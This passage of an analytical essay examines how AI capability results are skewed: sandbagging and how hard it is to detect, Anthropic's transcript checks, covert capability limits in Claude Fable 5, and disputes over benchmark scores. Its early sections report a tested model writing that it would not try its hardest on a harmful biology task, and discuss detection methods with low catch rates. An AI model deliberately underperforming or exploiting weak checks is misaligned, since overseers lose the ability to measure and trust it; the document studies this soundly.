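2. Training penalises holding back. Somebody must be able to tell the model's best work from its second best, or supply examples as good as its best. That is feasible for programs that either run or crash. It becomes doubtful when a model is better than its graders, or succeeds in ways that people would not. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so copying the experts might have made them worse.
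3. Training removes what it penalises. Redwood's analysis considers this likely for a simple habit, since a few examples are enough to remove refusals. It can fail when good examples are too few, when the model holds back too rarely to affect training much, or when reinforcement learning has no successful attempts to strengthen, as in the mathematics experiment of Greenblatt and colleagues.

Experiments with password-locked models mainly test the third premise, and only up to a level of performance the researchers already know how to reach. They cannot reveal an ability that nobody has seen the model use.

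A procedure that takes less work is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version that the developer has trained to comply with every request. This works only if the tester has listed all the likely reasons for underperformance, such as reluctance to do harm or a habit of imitating people, and if helpful-only training has removed most of them and the rest are improbable. Targeted sandbagging is the most likely to remain, because a model might hold back only on the few tests that matter most.

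Redwood's analysis lists three kinds of evidence that a model is not deliberately underperforming. The model may be unable to work out such a strategy, its scores may follow the trend set by earlier models, and it may do worse on harder problems in the usual way. Redwood judged the models of its day barely capable of the reasoning involved, but that judgement needs to be checked again for each new generation. Cedar's results showed no suspicious pattern, which makes normal-looking scores weaker evidence, at least when the developer is the suspect.

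These premises concern what a model might do by itself. If the worry is what people might do with the model, the testers only need to be at least as skilled and as numerous as the likely abusers. For example, a hundred full-time contractors could reasonably stand in for lone terrorists.

### Anthropic's case that its models hide little

Anthropic has to make such an argument about its own products and has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, assesses the abilities that covert misconduct would require, including reasoning opaquely, keeping secrets and acting carefully. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, covers one underlying model, released to the public as Fable 5 with extra safeguards and to vetted partners as Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards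 lifted. The card concludes that the model's covert abilities do not exceed those of earlier models, and rates the risk from misaligned actions as very low.

According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's report for February to July raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a critique of the company's reasoning, restates part of that reasoning as an assumption that models are unlikely to carry out misaligned actions in secret. It says this treats absence of evidence as evidence of absence, and that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect.

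A check that finds no sandbagging is stronger evidence of its absence the more often the check would catch a real case. Suppose the chance of sandbagging is 10% before a check that has no false positives. If the check catches 90% of real cases, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches half of them, the chance falls only to about 5%. Model organisms are the natural way to measure the catch rate, and results from the auditing game suggest that it is low for some methods.

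For the June release, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview grade 2,440 transcripts from tests of AI research, biology and computer security for signs of refusal or deliberate error. A researcher reviewed the nine that scored above a low threshold. In six of them, the tested model considered refusing a hazardous biology task and then made a proper attempt. In two, it wrote that it did not intend to try its hardest at the harmful part of such a task. In the last, it declined to cheat on a benchmark.

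The eight biology transcripts came from a helpful-only version of the model, which should have had no reluctance to do harm. Redwood had considered this reluctance one of the easier things to train away, but a little of it survived here. The two transcripts are also a partial answer to *Lessons from a Chimp*, because nobody had told the model to hold back. The answer is a mild one, since the model stated its motive openly and was not trying to look weak.

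Anthropic doubts that this distorted its conclusions. It saw no clear drop in the quality of the work, the helpful-only version usually pointed out the weaknesses in its own answers, and several of the most important tests involved harmless tasks. These arguments are reasonable for a model that thinks aloud but weaker for one that does not, because the check relied on reading transcripts, the method that found nothing against Cedar. The same document reports that the model often recognises tests but does not always say so, and that Anthropic's three measures of this recognition agreed only weakly.

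### The invisible limits in Claude Fable 5

The same system card, in its original form, also described a clear case of underperformance arranged by a developer. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it limited the model's usefulness for developing frontier language models, including work such as building training systems or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 also has restrictions on computer security and biology, but users are told when those apply. For AI development, the original wording, preserved in Willison (2026), was that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". The software would alter the request or the model's behaviour, and the user would get a weaker answer without knowing it. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

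Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes open-model researchers and people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that the company would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access to a leading model appalling.

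The main problem for capability disputes is that an outside tester could not have told whether Fable 5 was unable to do a task or the software was holding it back. The 0.03% figure does little to reduce this problem, because requests about training language models are a tiny share of all traffic but could be a large share of a test of AI research skill. Suppose such a test has 100 tasks, Fable 5 would normally solve 60% of them, and the limits apply to 30 tasks and cut its success on those to 20%. Its overall score falls to 48%. An outside tester would see only a model that was worse at some tasks than at others, as most models are. Harding and Sharadin's imaginary content filter would at least have been noticeable, because it blocked outputs outright.

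Anthropic did not set out to fool testers. The limits applied to anyone who asked about the subject, and the company had disclosed them publicly, though on one page of a 319-page report that few customers would read. Its own tests of AI research ability used Mythos 5. But a developer that wanted a low public score in this field could have used such limits to get one, and outsiders could not check how the limits were being used.

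Anthropic gave separate reasons for having the limits and for hiding them. In the revised card, it says it worries about speeding up AI development in general, and particularly about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and technical limits would stop those most willing to break the rules. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card, accepts that the company had legitimate reasons for the limits, including commercial ones, but considers the secrecy the serious mistake.

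Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation for the secrecy. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and apologised.

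Anthropic announced the change on 10 June and revised the system card the next day. Flagged requests in its own applications now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen the same fallback. A tester can now count the blocked tasks and report them as unmeasured. In the example above, the tester would report 60% on the 70 tasks that Fable 5 was free to attempt and no result for the other 30. A tester who ignored the notices would be averaging the scores of two models. The visible safeguard is also less precise, at least at first. Anthropic warned of more false alarms while it refined the system, and each one prevents outsiders from measuring the model on a harmless task.

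## Audits of published capability results

Experiments on prompts, scaffolds and sandbagging show how much a party could change a result. Researchers have also reviewed large numbers of published results to learn which way they lean. They found that academic papers mostly test models weaker than the best available, which makes AI look less capable than it is. On a popular leaderboard, companies could make their models look more capable by testing many versions and publishing the one they liked best.

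### How far papers trail the leading models

For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched the publications database OpenAlex for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 with words such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude" in their titles. The search returned 112,303 papers. They kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task, such as medical diagnosis or legal reasoning, and gave a numerical result. A DeepSeek model sorted the papers and recorded which models each had tested. It worked mainly from titles and abstracts because only about a quarter of the papers had machine-readable full text.

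For each paper, the auditors compared the most capable model tested with the most capable model publicly available at the time of the test. They measured the difference in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from scores on dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes that model m's score on benchmark b follows σ(α_b[C_m − D_b]), where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Fitting this formula to all the known scores gives a value of C for every model.

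The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Among the 12,668 papers whose models had a score, the median gap was 10.45 points. The leading models gained about 12.5 points a year over this period, so the gap is about ten months of progress. In one published version of the index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, both set to reason at length, were 10.4 points apart. They scored 58% and 91% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and 3% and 27% on a much harder set. The same gap might hardly show on an easy benchmark, because both models would score close to 100%.

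The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed testing dates. Only 18.4% of the full texts included a testing date. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If the real delay was longer, the best model available at the time was weaker and the true gap is smaller. Assuming a one-year delay lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, while assuming no delay raises it to 14.84.

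Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or three to four months of progress. At least a quarter of these papers tested a model as good as the best available. The 746 papers may not be typical, since 28% of medical papers gave a date and only 5% of coding papers did. Still, 3.52 is the only one of these medians that doesn't rest on guessed dates, so it should be included wherever 10.45 is quoted.

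Unclear model names add to the uncertainty. Many papers identify the model only as "ChatGPT", and the main analysis treats this as GPT-3.5 Turbo, even in papers from 2025. Matching the name to a model by date instead lowers the median gap to 9.01 points.

The gap grew by an estimated 4.07 points a year, with the models in papers improving about two thirds as fast as the leading ones. The growth is better supported than the size, because it appeared in all five fields, under every assumed delay and on two other capability scales. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite a survey by Bin Tareaf and colleagues of 11,628 records on language models in medicine, which measured the lag in time instead of capability and found it widening too.

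A second measure covered papers that tested one model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was available. The median difference was 12.63 points, but this figure depends heavily on one release date. In 2,588 of the 4,014 eligible papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose recorded release dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 is a day earlier, and using it reduces the median to 8.54.

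### Missing settings and conclusions about "AI"

Of the abstracts that reported tests of a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2% stated whether the mode was on. Abstracts are short, so full texts are a fairer test, but only 21.2% of full texts (111 of 524) stated this. Of the papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model.

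Reasoning mode alone can change a model's score by more than the gap between models. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score falls from 142.5 to 138.1 without extended reasoning, and its result on the competition mathematics problems falls from 78% to 36%. A paper that tested the best model of its day without extended reasoning could therefore show a gap of zero and still understate that model's capabilities by more than the 3.52 points.

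Many abstracts omit limits stated in their own methods sections. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusion about "AI" or language models in general (95% confidence interval 47% to 58%). Two people labeled a sample of 231 papers, and their labels were used to correct the DeepSeek model's errors. Relying on only one person would have given 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on whose labels were used. The odds of such a general conclusion rose by about 23% a year. Some of these conclusions may be justified, since the label covers papers that tested ten leading models as well as papers that tested a single old one.

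A paper is most likely to mislead when it tests an old model, omits settings and draws a sweeping conclusion. By a strict definition, 8.9% of papers in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning did all three. These papers tested a model at least 12 points behind the best one, had a gap in how they elicited the model's abilities or reported the settings, and generalised to "AI" without comparing the model with people. The share was 36.8% under a looser definition that accepted either the generalisation or the missing comparison as the third condition. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to address the problem.

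### No sign that critics pick weaker models

If people who want AI to fail choose weak models, papers with negative conclusions should show larger gaps than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered a test of this prediction and found no statistically significant difference. After they adjusted for field, year and journal, the gap was 0.29 points smaller in negative papers than in positive ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. If the DeepSeek model that labelled the conclusions was accurate, any average difference in the predicted direction is tiny. However, its agreement with the human labels fell slightly short of the standard set in advance, and the analysis omitted author affiliations, which the plan had included.

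The test also covers only the choice of model. The index would show no gap if a sceptic gave the newest model a careless prompt, no tools and a single attempt. It also would not account for the weeks an enthusiast might spend refining the prompt for an old model.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any experiments, so their audit does not show how many negative findings would no longer hold for a current model. A model ten months newer may fail at the same task. They also did not investigate why researchers used the models they did. Expense, limited access and slow publication are plausible reasons, and Gringras and Salahshoor explain in a footnote that "misrepresentation" in the paper's subtitle does not imply bad faith. They had committed in advance not to name any paper as a bad example.

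They list several departures from their own registered plan. They replaced the model that read the papers with a cheaper one, and they used a language model, under one author's direction, to settle disagreements between the two human coders. They also estimate that their search found only about 60% of the relevant papers in two closely related subject areas. None of this seems likely to reverse the main finding, since the papers they missed appeared to be slightly further behind.

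### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A developer has more to gain than outside academics from making its model look good. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is the leaderboard of user votes that Fleisig and colleagues later used in their simulations. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million of its contests, covering 243 models. They found that companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, see how each scored, and publish only the result they preferred. They counted 27 such versions from Meta between January and March 2025, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta was about to release Llama 4 at the time.

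*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for how much testing multiple versions raises the best score. In the main text, a simulation of testing 20 versions shows a gain of about 50 points, but a summary box gives about 100 points for only 10 versions. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 50-point lead over its opponent would win 57% of contests, and one with an 11-point lead would win 52%.

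Most of this disagreement is about how much scores vary between versions of a model. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. The best of 50 averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5. Singh and colleagues could not measure this variation at other companies because they could not see the scores of those companies' private versions.

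"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment in which two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, were entered on LMArena and scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. It was right, but a company that can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one. LMArena argued more convincingly that votes keep arriving after release, so an advantage due to luck shrinks. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

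A version of a model that suits the voters keeps its advantage when new votes are collected. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097 on LMArena, with nine models between them. LMArena sees helping companies find their best version as a benefit of its site, which is reasonable as long as voters reward what customers need. In a training experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training data from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate against a fixed opponent on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. As LMArena pointed out, an AI judge decided the Arena-Hard results, so they don't show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

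The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues describe it as an unstated privilege of a few companies. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may enter as many versions as the site has room for, and that large companies enter more because they build more. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. LMArena was defending its own product. Singh and several of the colleagues work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that they submitted models to it.

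### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The announcement, which Willison reproduces, gave a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". Developers could download a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder (2025). The Decoder adds that many models' scores were very close.

LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and said it was updating its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules had not expressly forbidden customised versions. Meta told the technology site The Verge that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat.

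Meta was also accused, more seriously, of training the models on test questions. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, called this "simply not true". The leaderboard result is not evidence either way, since a company can tailor a model to voters without training it on any benchmark's answers.

Clearer evidence of intent later came from inside the company. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to start his own AI company, so he was not a neutral witness. But Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

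### Laboratories' own scores on GPQA Diamond

Companies' claims have held up better on a standard benchmark with fixed answers. Epoch AI compared its own results on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond with the published results for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
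| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. Llama 4 Maverick also passed, which suggests that the problem with its launch was the customised chat version. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models the group was tracking at the time.

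Epoch AI's check could not have detected small exaggerations, because a difference had to reach 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Mistral had published no score of its own, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Six of the seven developers that reported their own scores gave higher figures than Epoch AI measured, and the reported scores were 1.1 points higher on average across all seven. If the true differences were zero, six or more of the seven would be higher by chance about one time in sixteen. A 1.1-point gap is roughly what a company would gain by publishing the better of two runs, if chance moves each run's score by about 2 points, but slightly better prompts could also explain it. Both sides used the same questions, so comparing the answers question by question would have been a more sensitive test.

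The sample also left out at least one large discrepancy. Anthropic claimed 65% on the same benchmark for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings and notes that people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt or temperature they used.

*Frontier Lag* also depends partly on the accuracy of companies' claims, because the index it uses includes some scores that developers reported themselves. If those scores were too high, the leading models would appear further ahead of the models in academic papers than they are. Epoch AI limits this risk by adding its own tests and results from independent leaderboards, and errors of a point or so on a benchmark would not account for a gap of 10.

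### From a pattern to a motive

Audits work best when they count omissions. Anyone can check, for example, whether a methods section says that reasoning was on, or whether a company published scores for all the versions it tested. With enough cases, an audit can also show the direction of the errors, as *Frontier Lag* does for the age of the models in academic papers.

Intent is much harder to establish, because the same record fits several motives. Meta may have tested 27 versions to find a flattering score or simply to compare candidates for release. A 2025 paper may report tests of GPT-3.5 because its author wanted the model to fail, or because the author had no budget and the journal was slow. To distinguish these motives, an investigator needs to know which results the party had already seen when it chose what to publish. The investigator can learn this from internal messages, a log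 of discarded runs or an insider's account, but seldom from published papers and leaderboards.

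## Public disputes over what the same model can do

When two parties argue in public about the same model, each has a reason to expose test choices that the other did not mention. Auditors of papers and leaderboards rarely get that kind of help. The five disputes below revealed computing budgets, problem sets, prompts and a funding agreement that readers of the original claims knew little or nothing about.

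### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist several hours. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that every product then available scored below 2%. o3 scored over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a lot of computing per question. The quotation is from BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The exact figure was 25.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

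OpenAI had a new model, o3, to promote, and it had also paid for the FrontierMath benchmark used to test it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and can see all of them and all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising that set of 50 when it published the explanation, after the o3 announcement. It had needed OpenAI's permission to name its sponsor, and got it only ahead of the launch. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was paying. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised after one of its contractors complained online. In his statement, quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot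 Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

Epoch AI ran that test in April 2025, after OpenAI had released o3 to the public, and measured about 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have had a better scaffold, it may have used more computing power, and it used 180 problems while Epoch AI used 290. BusinessGhana adds that the results OpenAI published in December included both the higher score Chen had quoted and a lower one that matched Epoch AI's.

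The 15-point difference is too large to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 4 points. The change of problems cannot explain all of it either. o3's score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained those 180 problems and o3 had failed every added one, it would still have scored about 16%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the public o3 was a different model from the December preview, tuned for chat and products, and that customers could not buy as much computing as the preview had used. On ARC-AGI-1, an older set of abstract puzzles, the preview had scored 76% with a low computing budget and 88% with a high one. The public o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. Part of that drop may be due to training data, because OpenAI said it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1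 dataset. The model that earned the publicized scores was not the one customers received, as also happened with Llama 4 Maverick a few months after the preview.

ARC Prize also tested the public o3 at high effort, but it answered only 37 of 100 tasks, getting 82% of those right. Depending on the score they wanted, someone could have published the 82%, or counted the 63 missing answers as wrong and published 30%. ARC Prize kept both figures off its leaderboard because the tasks o3 answered first were mostly the easier ones.

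Epoch AI's later experiments with another OpenAI model, GPT-5, give a rough idea of how much computing alone could have added. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 25% with a budget of 100,000 tokens per problem and 29% with ten times as many. The model solved 46% of the problems at least once over 32 runs, but that is a ceiling for any method of choosing among the 32 answers, and real methods fall well short of such ceilings. On another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent went from 41.6% to only 44.4% when software picked the most confident of up to eight attempts. If o3 behaved similarly, a bigger token budget would account for a few of the 15 points. The scaffold, the selection of answers and the different model would have to account for most of the rest, but no published test separates the effects of these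 factors.

OpenAI's baseline for o3 changed when it had a newer product to sell. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports that the agent scored 27.4% on FrontierMath and says it beat previous models by a wide margin. The gain would have been only about two points over the 25.2% reported for o3 in December 2024. OpenAI instead used o3's score from Epoch AI's test, which allowed no browser and at most 100,000 tokens per answer. OpenAI gave its agent a browser, a terminal and 128,000 tokens. A footnote discloses all of these settings. The differences mattered, since the agent solved 14 problems that no other model in Epoch AI's collection had solved, and Epoch AI thinks this is most likely because only the agent could search the web.

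It is also unresolved whether access to the problems helped OpenAI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 52% of the main set's problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it lacked. The second group has only 53 problems, and the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so a real advantage of 10 points and no advantage are both plausible. On the hardest problems, the model solved 25% of those whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of those whose solutions it lacked. Neither result settles whether access helped o3, which is an older model.

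The benchmark both sides used was also faulty. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that known uncorrected errors affected 2%. When Epoch AI uses old scores in its capabilities index, it now treats 57% as the maximum on the main set. On that scale, 25.2% becomes about 44% and 10% becomes about 18%. The ratio between the two claims stays the same, but the three quarters of problems that o3 left unsolved partly reflected errors in the test and so overstated what the model could not do.

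### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper by six Apple researchers, reported that reasoning models' accuracy on four kinds of puzzle fell to zero once the puzzles became large enough. Many readers took this as proof that the models do not really reason. The finding suited Apple commercially because it had no leading reasoning model of its own, but nothing in the experiments suggests that this commercial interest shaped them.

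The best known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so the tester can make the puzzle harder by adding disks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks.

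Shojaee and colleagues ran 25 samples for each puzzle at each size, allowing the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per sample. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, but only for accuracy. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and all the models failed on large ones. As puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method did not help.

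Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days. By Lawsen's account, Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing and deserved to be first author, which is slightly awkward because the paper defends models that include one of Anthropic's. The most damaging point, which needs no experiment, is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet Apple used such instances and marked every answer to them as a failure. Lawsen also noticed that the block puzzle's instructions asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any valid one, even though Apple's checker accepted either.

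Lawsen blamed the Tower of Hanoi failures on the length of the answer. At about 10 tokens per move, the list of moves for 13 disks no longer fits into 64,000 tokens. The table adds a simple calculation of how often a model would write a flawless list if it made independent errors at a constant rate.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Flawless at 99.9% per move | Flawless at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
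| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | practically 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% | practically 0 |

The token limit therefore explains failures at 13 disks well but most of Apple's results poorly, because most models collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen concedes this and argues instead that the models chose to stop. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model that stops for this reason isn't trying to finish, so its failure isn't evidence that it can't finish. Choosing to stop would also fit Apple's observation that the models reasoned less as the puzzles grew. But one quoted output doesn't show how many of the failures happened this way.

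The last two columns suggest that a small error rate can produce a sharp collapse in accuracy, because the task doubles in length with every disk. With a slip rate of 1%, accuracy falls from 28% at seven disks to almost zero at ten, without any change in how the model works. Lawsen discusses a version of this argument and objects that it assumes models cannot notice and adapt to their own limits. Still, a sharp collapse need not mark a new kind of barrier.

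Lawsen's retest asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, instead of the list of moves itself. Four models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen gives no counts and says there was no money for enough trials. Lawsen refers to "the same models", but Apple had tested only one of the four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program is a standard exercise in programming courses (move all but the largest disk aside, move the largest, put the rest back on top), so a model could have written it from memory. The retest shows that the models knew the method, but it does not answer Apple's complaint that models fail to carry out the method even when they know it or have just been given it. The difference between knowing the method and carrying it out matters much less in practice if the model has a tool that runs programs, because the program will print all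 32,767 moves correctly.

Later models do far better on other kinds of puzzles. In April 2025, ARC Prize measured less than 3% for o3 on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of abstract puzzles. A later American government evaluation, described by NIST, scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 79% on the same benchmark's semi-private questions. GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's memory features, achieved a near-perfect score on the games of ARC-AGI-3, which also require long sequences of actions. These results are strong evidence against the broad reading of Apple's paper, that reasoning models had reached a limit. They are weaker evidence about writing out a thousand moves by hand without an error, which is a different skill.

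### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it would not release the model generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic instead gave access to a consortium called Project Glasswing, whose members were to repair important software before similar models became widely available. It wrote that careless releases could give attackers the advantage in the short term. The company had reasons to make the model sound formidable, because the claim advertised the product and supported Anthropic's long-standing argument that frontier models need careful handling.

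The challenge came from AISLE, a company that sells AI security software. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap, openly available models "recovered much of the same analysis" of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models AISLE tried detected Anthropic's main example, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. Another small model reconstructed the core of a 27-year-old flaw in a related system, OpenBSD. Fort concluded that the system around the model, which is what AISLE sells, is the valuable part.

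AISLE changed the task significantly when it "isolated the relevant code" before showing it to the models, as it says in the passage quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. Mythos had to find the flaws in large bodies of software, while AISLE's models had to recognise them in a short extract. Readers quickly noticed the difference, and one commenter in the same discussion compared Mythos's task to finding a needle in a haystack and AISLE's to telling a needle from a single straw.

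The same commenter pointed to the false alarms. AISLE's models flagged the flaw in all 18 cases where it was present, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 cases where there was none. That rate would make a search of a whole program impractical, even though it looks like a minor fault in a test on isolated extracts. If a program has 10,000 functions and one serious flaw, a model that raises a false alarm on two thirds of the harmless functions would report the real flaw along with about 6,700 false ones. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would leave about 100 false reports to check for each real flaw.

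This doesn't refute Fort's conclusion about systems. A company with software to narrow 10,000 functions to a handful and filter out false alarms might do well with a cheap model. But in AISLE's test, the narrowing came from Anthropic's announcement. AISLE measured the small models' contribution to such a system and assumed the rest was in place.

Semgrep, which also sells software for scanning code, came closer to a fair retest. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Semgrep gave open models and leading ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a good coding scaffold and tools, and asked them to find vulnerabilities in the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. This was still easier than searching a whole operating system, because the models knew which file to read. In an exchange with AISLE under the essay, its author writes that without hints, even the leading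 models did not identify the flaws. AISLE had meanwhile published a follow-up in which small models found the FreeBSD flaw again, but not the more complicated OpenBSD one.

The essay fairly credits AISLE's researchers with acknowledging that building a working attack, rather than just finding the flaw, might need a model like Mythos. Much of the public discussion left that out. The Decoder's headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, for example, claims more than the underlying test supports.

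The dispute left open how much of Anthropic's lead came from the model. Semgrep's result is a set of failures, some of which might have been successes with a different scaffold or a few hundred more attempts. A clean comparison would run Mythos and the small models through the same search with the same budget and count false alarms, but most outsiders could not run Mythos.

### The American government's tests of Chinese models

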